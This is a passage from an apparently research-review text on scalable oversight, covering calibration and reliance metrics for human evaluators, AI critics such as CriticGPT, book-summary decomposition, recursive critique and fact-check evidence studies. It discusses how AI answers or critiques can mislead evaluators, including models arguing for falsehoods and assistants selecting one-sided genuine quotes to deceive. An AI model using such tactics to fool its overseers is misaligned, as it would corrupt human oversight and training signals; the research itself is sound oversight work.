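Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy directly. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and N is the total. Our evaluator uses only one level of confidence at a time, so each condition has a single bin. The error is |0.70 − 0.70| = 0 when she works alone and |0.77 − 0.90| = 0.13 with help.

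Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Working alone, the evaluator is slightly underconfident when the AI is right and overconfident by 20 points when it is wrong, yet her overall calibration error is zero. With help, she is perfectly calibrated when the AI is right, with 90% accuracy and 0.9 confidence, but overconfident by 65 points when it is wrong. The measured error also depends on how verdicts are binned, and small bins are noisy. Even if an evaluator's true accuracy at 0.7 confidence is exactly 70%, the observed accuracy in a bin of ten verdicts will be off by at least ten points about three times in four.

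Our evaluator can be well calibrated even if her confidence doesn't help identify her mistakes. Discrimination is how much surer she is of her correct verdicts than of her wrong ones. The usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Our evaluator never varies her confidence, so every pair is a tie and she scores 0.5.

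Suppose that, working alone, she had instead been 0.9 confident in 50 verdicts, of which 45 were right, and 0.5 confident in the other 50, of which 25 were right. Her accuracy would still be 70% and her calibration error would still be zero, but her AUROC would be 0.74 and her Brier score would improve to 0.17. A supervisor could send the 50 doubtful verdicts, which include 25 of her 30 mistakes, to someone else for review.

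AUROC depends only on the order of an evaluator's confidence ratings, so it would stay the same if she halved all of them. Researchers can correct general overconfidence by rescaling her ratings afterwards, but that may not help identify mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found when they adjusted the confidence of AI systems.

### Confident errors, thresholds and "I don't know"

The confident-error rate is the share of all verdicts that are wrong and made with confidence at or above a threshold. The choice of threshold can reverse the result. At a threshold of 0.8, the help raises our evaluator's rate from 0% to 23%. At 0.65, her unaided mistakes also count, and the help appears to lower the rate from 30% to 23%. At 0.95, the rate is 0% in both conditions.

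Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the data, preferably at the confidence level where people would act differently. Suppose a second opinion takes one hour, always finds any mistake, and saves five hours of repairs when it finds one. It is worth getting whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in five, so the natural threshold is 0.8. For an AI agent with access to a hospital's records, the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the time spent on a check, so the threshold should be much higher.

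It also helps to report the two kinds of mistake separately. Of the 23 confident errors, 15 are wrong answers that she accepted and 8 are right answers that she rejected. Training the AI on her verdicts would reward it for the first group and penalise it for the second. If she were approving an agent's actions, the 15 mistaken approvals would be much more worrying than the 8 mistaken rejections.

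Some tests let the evaluator say "I don't know". Researchers should then report how often she does so, her accuracy on the questions she answers, and the share of all questions she gets right. If our unaided evaluator had said "I don't know" on 20 of the 30 questions she got wrong and 20 of the 70 she got right, she would have declined to answer 40% of the questions. She would have been right on 50 of the 60 she answered, or 83%, but on only 50% of the full 100. A reader who saw only the 83% might think she had become a better judge.

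A fall in this rate after help is equally ambiguous, because she may have learned something or the AI may have talked her into an opinion. Checking how many of the 40 new verdicts were correct would show which. If only 20 were, she would be guessing on cases where she had previously admitted she was unsure.

### What changed between the first answer and the last

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, in which people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. q₁ and q₀ would be enough to measure reliance under that definition. But *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led the evaluator to make a mistake, so its measures also use the answer she gave before seeing the advice.

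The evaluator's first answer, the AI's answer and the evaluator's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. The totals in our example don't determine how many cases follow each sequence. The table assumes that she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | Usual name | Schemmer and colleagues' name |
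|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Excluded |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
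| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Excluded |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded |

She over-relies on the AI 15 times by the usual count, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues' count is 5, because it excludes the 10 questions on which she had already made the same mistake. Two studies that both report "over-reliance" may therefore be counting different things.

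Schemmer and colleagues then calculate two rates from the cases where the evaluator and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is the share of her initial mistakes that she corrects when the AI is right (12/20 = 60%). Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially correct answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong (5/10 = 50%). Different behavior could produce the same totals. If she kept only 2 of those 10 correct answers but discovered 3 of the AI's other errors after reading its reasons, she would still catch 5 errors, but her relative self-reliance would be 20%.

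Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants received advice from a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than today's language models, on reviews chosen so that it was wrong half the time. When the interface highlighted the words behind the classifier's prediction, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance was 69% with highlighting and 72% without, a difference that chance could explain. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them much more vulnerable to bad advice, but they still did not judge significantly more accurately than they had alone.

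Other explanations have involved a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, when 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Showing people that the system's two assessments agreed made them follow its advice more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

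When one group works with advice and another without it, researchers can't compare each person's answers before and after advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead estimates acceptance of the advice from the difference between the groups. If 60% of the unaided group already agreed with the AI on a case and 80% of the advised group did, the advice would have raised agreement by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. This is a group average, so it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

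Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out the 70 questions on which our evaluator and the AI initially agreed. On 10 of these, both were wrong, and her confidence in the wrong answer rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Researchers can capture such changes by subtracting the probability she assigned to the correct answer before the help from the probability she assigned to it afterwards. The average change in our example is +0.136, but it is +0.22 where the AI was right and −0.20 where it was wrong. Some of the change may come from thinking about the question twice, so a fair comparison needs a group that reconsiders its answers without the help.

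### Whether the method rewards the truth

All these results depend partly on how often the AI happens to be right. If the evaluator's verdicts train the AI, it also matters whether the AI would have earned more by deceiving her. To find out, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have an AI argue for the true answer to a question in one run and for the false answer in another. Their agent score difference is

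ASD = ln p_true − ln p_false,

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability she gives the false answer after the AI argues for that. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. They need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive score means that the AI does better by telling the truth.

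One argument against using accuracy alone involves a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so the judge would be over 90% accurate. But she would also have believed a lie. She assigns probability 1 to the AI's answer whether it is true or false, so the agent score difference is zero.

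We can't calculate a real agent score difference from our example, because the AI's right and wrong answers are to different questions. But a rough substitute shows that the effect of helping the evaluator depends on how the AI is rewarded. If the AI earned a point for each answer she accepted, being right would earn it 0.25 points more than being wrong when she worked alone, and 0.15 more when she had help. If it instead earned the probability she gave its answer, help would increase the advantage slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

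Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and other 2024 models as the advocates. The version they used, based on the Brier score, simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false) and has a maximum of 2. The judge scored 1.24 when it ignored the advocates, about 0.3 when it questioned a single advocate, and about 1.4 when it heard a debate. No people took part, so the results mainly illustrate the measure. The measure also assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that deceives on its own initiative. Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining a method's worst scores as well as its average, because an average can hide rare disasters.

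### Too few errors, and errors in the scoring

Our evaluator's error-catching rate fell from 50% to 25%, a difference of only five answers. If the help had no effect and each change of verdict was equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. All 12 changes on the AI's right answers would go in the same direction only one time in 2,048. A study of this size would probably report a significant gain in accepting right answers and "no significant effect" on catching errors, even though the error-catching rate changed more.

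To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25% between separate groups, researchers need about 58 judgements of wrong answers in each group. Getting that many takes about 290 judgements per group if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 2,900 if it is wrong 2% of the time. These figures assume that the judgements are independent. 58 judgements from one person, or from 58 people on the same trick question, contain much less information.

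Comparing majority votes can also mislead when panels differ in size. If evaluators are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three evaluators and 87% with seven. Shi and colleagues found that on one set of questions, their unassisted panels had about seven responses per question and their assisted panels about three, which had reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another set, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. The discarded answers accounted for most of the apparent benefit of assistance.

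Mistakes in the answer key distort confidence measures especially badly. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the labels in a dataset to be accurate, which allows a key that is wrong on one question in ten. If an evaluator knew every answer and stated 0.99 confidence each time, researchers using such a key would record a 10% confident-error rate and a logarithmic score of 0.47. That is hardly better than the 0.50 the evaluator would get by stating 0.8 confidence in everything our AI said.

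Experts could remove many of these false alarms by rechecking every apparent confident error. They should also recheck a random sample of the verdicts that match the key, without being told which verdicts match. Otherwise they will only correct the key in the evaluator's favour, and mistakes she shares with the key will still count as correct.

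## Written critiques and smaller subtasks

Written critiques and decomposition (splitting a judgement into subtasks) reduce how much the evaluator has to read. As a result, she may miss a fault that the critic overlooked or that shows only when several parts are read together.

### How a critic learns to write useful comments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to write critiques of model outputs. In one example, a model summarises the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", a video game character, so a useful critique points out that the summary should mention the game.

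People first wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the model learned to imitate those critiques. They then marked model-written critiques as helpful or unhelpful, and the model learned to predict the marks. Its helpfulness score for a critique is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), where P(yes) is the probability it gives to "helpful" and P(no) the probability it gives to "unhelpful". The score matters because the model had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect.

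In the human trial, labelers listed every fault they could find in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight model critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, and could click one to copy it into their own list. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

Labelers found faults in 54% of the model's own summaries without help and in 78% when shown critiques. The increase might have come from labelers accepting bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries and record the hidden fault in each one in advance. Labelers found that fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote those summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

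Labelers wrote more invalid critiques with help, even though the percentage of valid critiques stayed stable. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 per summary without help to 0.96 with it, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Since every misleading summary had a fault, this check couldn't show how often the critiques would turn people against a sound summary.

Saunders and colleagues also compared their models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closes in larger models. A model may therefore rate an answer as probably wrong without producing a comment that helps a person see why.

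### CriticGPT and the people who worked with it

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. To create its training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and explained the bug. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether each one identified the bug, whether it included invented problems or nitpicks, and how useful it was overall. The researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT on these ratings.

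When a bug had been inserted into the code, raters could check critiques against it. They agreed with each other less when rating critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings did worse.

The contractors who reviewed code by hand reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. OpenAI's announcement gives 63% as the rate at which CriticGPT was preferred to ChatGPT, so it is unclear which comparison the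 number describes.

In the combined condition, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments and seldom added their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than those of people working alone. So the reviewers mostly helped by removing false comments, and they were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT had missed.

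CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The critiques may also have convinced some contractors of faults that didn't exist, and there was no independent record of the answers' faults to check this against.

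In the controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who began with a review from ChatGPT, a less specialised critic, found no more planted bugs than reviewers who worked by hand. On average, ChatGPT's reviews missed over half of those bugs.

### More real faults, more invented ones

McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. They sampled 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

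reward-model score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. The better setting depends on how well the evaluator can tell real bugs from invented ones.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A cautious critic flags 10 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones, while an aggressive critic flags 16 wrong answers and 32 right ones. The evaluator accepts every answer that isn't flagged. The table shows how many of her verdicts are correct. She would get 80 right by accepting every answer.

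| How the evaluator treats flags | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
|---|---|---|
| Believes all of them | 86 | 64 |
| Dismisses 90% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 89 | 91 |
| Dismisses 44% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 87 | 76 |

The rates in the last row come from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of those judgements. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgements. Judging videos is very different from reviewing code, but if evaluators were no better than this at spotting false flags, they would do worse with the aggressive critic than if they had no critic and accepted everything.

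OpenAI faced the same choice when it trained a code reviewer for its Codex programming system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, value a comment that has probability *p* of being correct at

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking it) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a missed bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment is worth showing when *p*, the probability that it is right, is above 37.5%. If the bug would waste 600 minutes, the threshold drops to about 5%. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more bugs to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many. For automatic checks during training, they prefer to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms. The formula assumes that checking a comment settles whether it is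 true, which becomes less likely as the code gets harder for the person to understand.

Using several critics doesn't remove the problem. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), adding AI reviewers uncovered more of the important bugs but also raised more false alarms. Having an AI recheck the comments removed some false alarms but could also discard real bugs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we can't tell how many mistaken comments a person would have to read to find those 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

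### What newer trials with people have found

The Codex reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can read a whole code repository and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only short snippets. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when given this access. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for comments on human-written code and 46% for those on code that Codex had written by itself.

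These figures come from everyday use, without a comparison group. An author may change code to satisfy a mistaken comment, and the figures do not count bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

Several other studies measured what people thought of AI critiques. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred an AI review at the start to one on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), organisers of the AAAI-26 conference collected 5,834 survey responses about AI reviews of submitted papers. Respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This preference is encouraging, but reviewers will also find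 a false criticism helpful if they believe it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) came closer to testing accuracy by having 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. The points they accepted included one from Claude 4.5 that no human reviewer had raised and that an expert called a major issue. Another expert thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters but lacked points that come from years of experience.

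A shared critique can also make evaluators less independent. In a very small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Nobody knows which ratings were more accurate. But if four people rely on one critique, a mistake in it can affect all four, and a majority vote won't correct it.

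Evaluators who notice a problem don't always change their verdict. The *EduPanel* experts usually agreed less with planted errors than with correct judgements, yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Recchia and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage from either opposing arguments or AI guidance on what to research. In *ExCritique* (2026), people found more faulty AI explanations with a visual interface than with a baseline tool, even in a short session, so better ways of displaying outputs may help, in addition to better critics.

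### Checking a book summary in pieces

Reading a novel to judge a one-page summary of it takes many hours. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* by using a fixed form of the decomposition that iterated amplification proposes. Their method, which used models from the GPT-3 family, worked roughly as follows for a novel of 120,000 words (the round numbers are illustrative).

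1. A simple program cuts the book into 120 sections of 1,000 words, and the model summarises each in about 100 words.
2. The program joins the section summaries in groups of 12, and the model condenses each group of 1,200 words into about 120. There are now ten summaries, each covering a tenth of the book.
3. The model condenses those ten into one summary of the whole book.

At each step the model can also see earlier summaries from the same level, so it knows what has happened so far. The evaluator may judge any of the 131 summaries, but she compares it only with the text that the model condensed. To judge the final summary, she reads ten shorter summaries and not the novel itself. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if people had read whole books. The tree of summaries also lets her trace a suspicious claim back to its source.

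Two labelers read each of 40 new books in full and rated summaries of it. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 and over 15% of them 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. The full-book summaries got lower ratings than the individual steps had.

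### Errors that no single part reveals

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". An evaluator with the same passage might well accept this. At the next level, another evaluator would see a proposal in the section summary and expect to find one in the longer summary, so she could do her own step perfectly and still approve a false account of the book.

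A summary can also lose something important without containing a false statement at any level. Wu and colleagues describe a romance or a resentment that builds through many details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, so a major theme of the book disappears. In a mystery, a detail may look trivial until the last chapter. A better way of splitting up the book might help with the dance, but Wu and colleagues doubt it would solve every problem of this kind.

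Factored cognition is the study of whether a group can do complex thinking when each person sees only a small part of the problem. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with short structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People who judged only the top-level claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Evaluations that went one or two levels further down did better, because arguments for false claims sometimes contained a step that looked implausible by itself.

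Longer arguments contain more steps that someone can object to, rightly or wrongly. If participants wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, a sound argument of 20 steps would get at least one mistaken objection 64% of the time. Ought concluded that its method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

An argument can also mislead even though every statement in it is true. Suppose ridership on a bus line fell in March and the city raised fares in May. A report that mentions the fare increase first and omits the dates suggests that it caused the fall. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) built a test from texts that rearrange true statements in this way. Automatic checkers that verify one fact at a time struggled with them, and a checker that also examined the order of events did over 8% better. The test had no human participants, but an evaluator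 who checked facts in isolation would have the same weakness. In their study of 416 raters, which the next section covers, Shi and colleagues also tried giving subtasks to an AI system.

### Judging the critique instead of the answer

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that a critique may be easier to judge than the answer it addresses, that a critique of that critique may be easier still, and that this pattern might hold at every level. For example, someone who could not find the error in a long proof might still follow a critique that identifies the key step.

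The experiment had 32 graduates work on multiple-choice exam questions, 64 for each exam. Some participants answered a question and showed their reasoning. Others compared two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Another participant read both answers and two critiques before answering. Because this last answer builds on four earlier pieces of work, a fair comparison is with a vote among enough critique writers to match the total effort approximately.

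| Exam | Answer | Critique | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and participants became more confident. But the advantage over a vote ranged from zero to four percentage points, and a single question accounts for 1.6 points. Most of the improvement could therefore come from using more people's work. Participants did more than follow the majority of the earlier answers, which would have given only 81% accuracy in mathematics.

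Experiments in which AI systems write the answers and critiques matter more for oversight. Wen and colleagues used two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, on harder questions that the AI answered better than the participants did.

| Exam and model | People alone | AI's first answers | People shown AI answers | People shown AI critiques | People shown AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
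| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Accuracy doesn't rise at every level in any of the four rows. The changes after people first see the AI's answers are mostly small, and with 64 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of nearly six points, so the data neither confirm nor rule out that each level is easier. Much of the first jump in accuracy could come from people deferring to the AI. On the English questions, people shown the larger model's answers scored 67.2%, and they could have scored about 65.6% by copying one of those answers each time.

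A further experiment without people suggests why extra levels of critique may not help. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two wrong answers, it reached the correct answer only 1.1% of the time, and the next two levels reached it at most 1.6% of the time. Newer models may recover more often, but a critique of critiques can still repeat a mistake made at every level below it.

### Signs that the help is failing

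Overall accuracy can look healthy while the critiques or subtasks are failing, so it is worth watching how evaluators use them.

| Sign | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators delete comments but almost never add any | They are reviewing the critic's list instead of the answer | Plant faults that the critic misses, including omissions |
| Evaluators approve nearly everything the critic doesn't flag | They treat silence as proof that the answer is sound | Hide the empty reviews from half of them and compare error-catching rates |
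| Evaluators dismiss true and false comments equally often | They can't tell which comments are right | Mix in comments that experts have already checked |
| Evaluators agree more but are right no more often | One shared critique has replaced several opinions | Give each evaluator a different critique, and give some none |
| Every part passes but the whole is poor | An early error has spread, or the fault lies between the parts | Have someone read a sample of the originals in full |
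| Another level of critique raises confidence but not accuracy | The extra level persuades people without informing them | Compare it with a vote at the level below that takes the same effort |

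## Suggested answers, explanations and evidence

Suppose an assistant has checked the ridership forecast in the transit report. It could give the evaluator a verdict with an explanation and a confidence level, or it could show her the passenger counts that page 41 is based on and let her compare them with the forecast herself. The verdict is quicker to use, but she may accept it when it is wrong. Comparing the counts with the forecast takes more work, and she may misread them.

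### Ten ways to show a fact-check

Jain and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested this choice on a smaller task, in which people decided whether a single sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave ordinary users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key.

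The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. For a claim that strawberries are rich in vitamin C, it might quote one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. A rater who sees only these quotes has to work out for herself whether they support the claim.

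To measure the fact-checker's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, and it was right about only 60.5% of these, so it was not obvious that it could help anyone judge them.

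Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then judged these doubtful sentences. All raters could search the web. One group had no AI help, and each of the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output with a warning that it might be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All doubtful sentences | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
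|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row, since 0.605 × 0.86 + 0.395 × 0.45 ≈ 0.698. Seeing an explanation and a verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the fact-checker was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, and they didn't make raters less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong.

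Raters also over-relied on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict and confidence level without an explanation. Accuracy on the fact-checker's mistakes was also lower when raters saw only a verdict, or an explanation without a verdict, but chance could explain these drops. Because the groups were small, this is weak evidence that showing a verdict alone is safe.

Quotes helped even when the fact-checker had reached the wrong verdict, perhaps because it had found the right page but misread it, and a person could read the same passage correctly. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted the sentences by the final verdict and did not check whether the quotes were sound. We therefore can't tell from their result how people cope with misleading evidence. The software guaranteed that each quote came word for word from a web page, but an assistant trying to deceive an evaluator could choose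 genuine quotes that all favoured one side.

The researchers also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for raters who got at least 80% of their judgements right. Unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, so some of the earlier mistakes may have come from lack of effort. But raters who saw explanations and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. The overall advantage of evidence shrank to 3.5 points, which chance could explain. Every form of help also made raters slower.

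### Giving people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues had singled out the 280 doubtful sentences because they wanted to use the fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences people should judge. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people, in an earlier wave of the study, was right 80.6% of the time. Handing every sentence to people would therefore have lowered accuracy. On the doubtful sentences, though, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, nearly 11 points better than the fact-checker. When people judged those 280 and the fact-checker judged the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

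The fact-checker was correct on roughly 169 of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote of unaided people was correct on roughly 200. When people saw search results and quotes, their majority vote was correct on roughly 237, which raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. The combination had achieved complementarity, meaning that people and the fact-checker together were more accurate than either alone.

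The researchers picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. Routing also missed most of the fact-checker's roughly 236 mistakes. About 111 were on doubtful sentences, but the other 125 were on sentences where it was confident, which nobody reviewed. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

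### How practice removed the benefit

Evidence may not account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Participants cast the unaided votes in the first wave, when they were new to the task, and the assisted votes in a later wave that was open to everyone who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have helped.

A third wave gave a fairer comparison because raters from the pool, who were now experienced, worked with and without help during the same period. Individual raters without help scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Those who saw the fact-checker's whole output, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than raters without help.

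After routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the whole output. Practice alone therefore produced about half of the apparent improvement from evidence in the earlier comparison, even though the third wave had fewer votes per sentence.

An experienced rater may already know how to find the right web page, so the quotes save her a search she could have done herself. She also makes more correct judgements, so there are more cases in which a wrong verdict could mislead her. But the study compared the pool of raters at different times, so part of the improvement could have come from better raters being more likely to return. Many raters had also practised on fact-checking tasks for other teams.

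A one-hour trial with newcomers could be quite misleading for anyone who employs evaluators full-time. An assistant that helps evaluators in the first week may no longer help by the third month, or may start to lower their accuracy, even if its own quality hasn't changed.

### Two suggested answers

Evidence works well for fact-checking because one web page can often settle the question. But evaluators also have to judge things that no quotation can settle, such as whether an AI agent is hiding something. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, long stories, reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in 2025, correctly answered 68.9% of the test questions, excluding one source that was too easy for it. The majority vote of untrained people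 was correct on 49.9%.

In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. The researchers tried this only on questions where the model was least confident, and the results include 122 of these. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is less than one question better than the model's 37.7% alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

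In another condition, the model split each question into an average of nearly nine subtasks, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into one. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science.

The subtask method produced no correct answers on deception. The question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the model created subtasks about the topic of the conversation. If the assistant had been giving gardening advice, people received subtasks about gardening and none about the assistant's behaviour. These breakdowns are rough, since only about 30 of the low-confidence questions concerned deception, and the researchers reserved some of those for setting thresholds. Still, the cause of the failure is obvious, and a later study tried to fix it.

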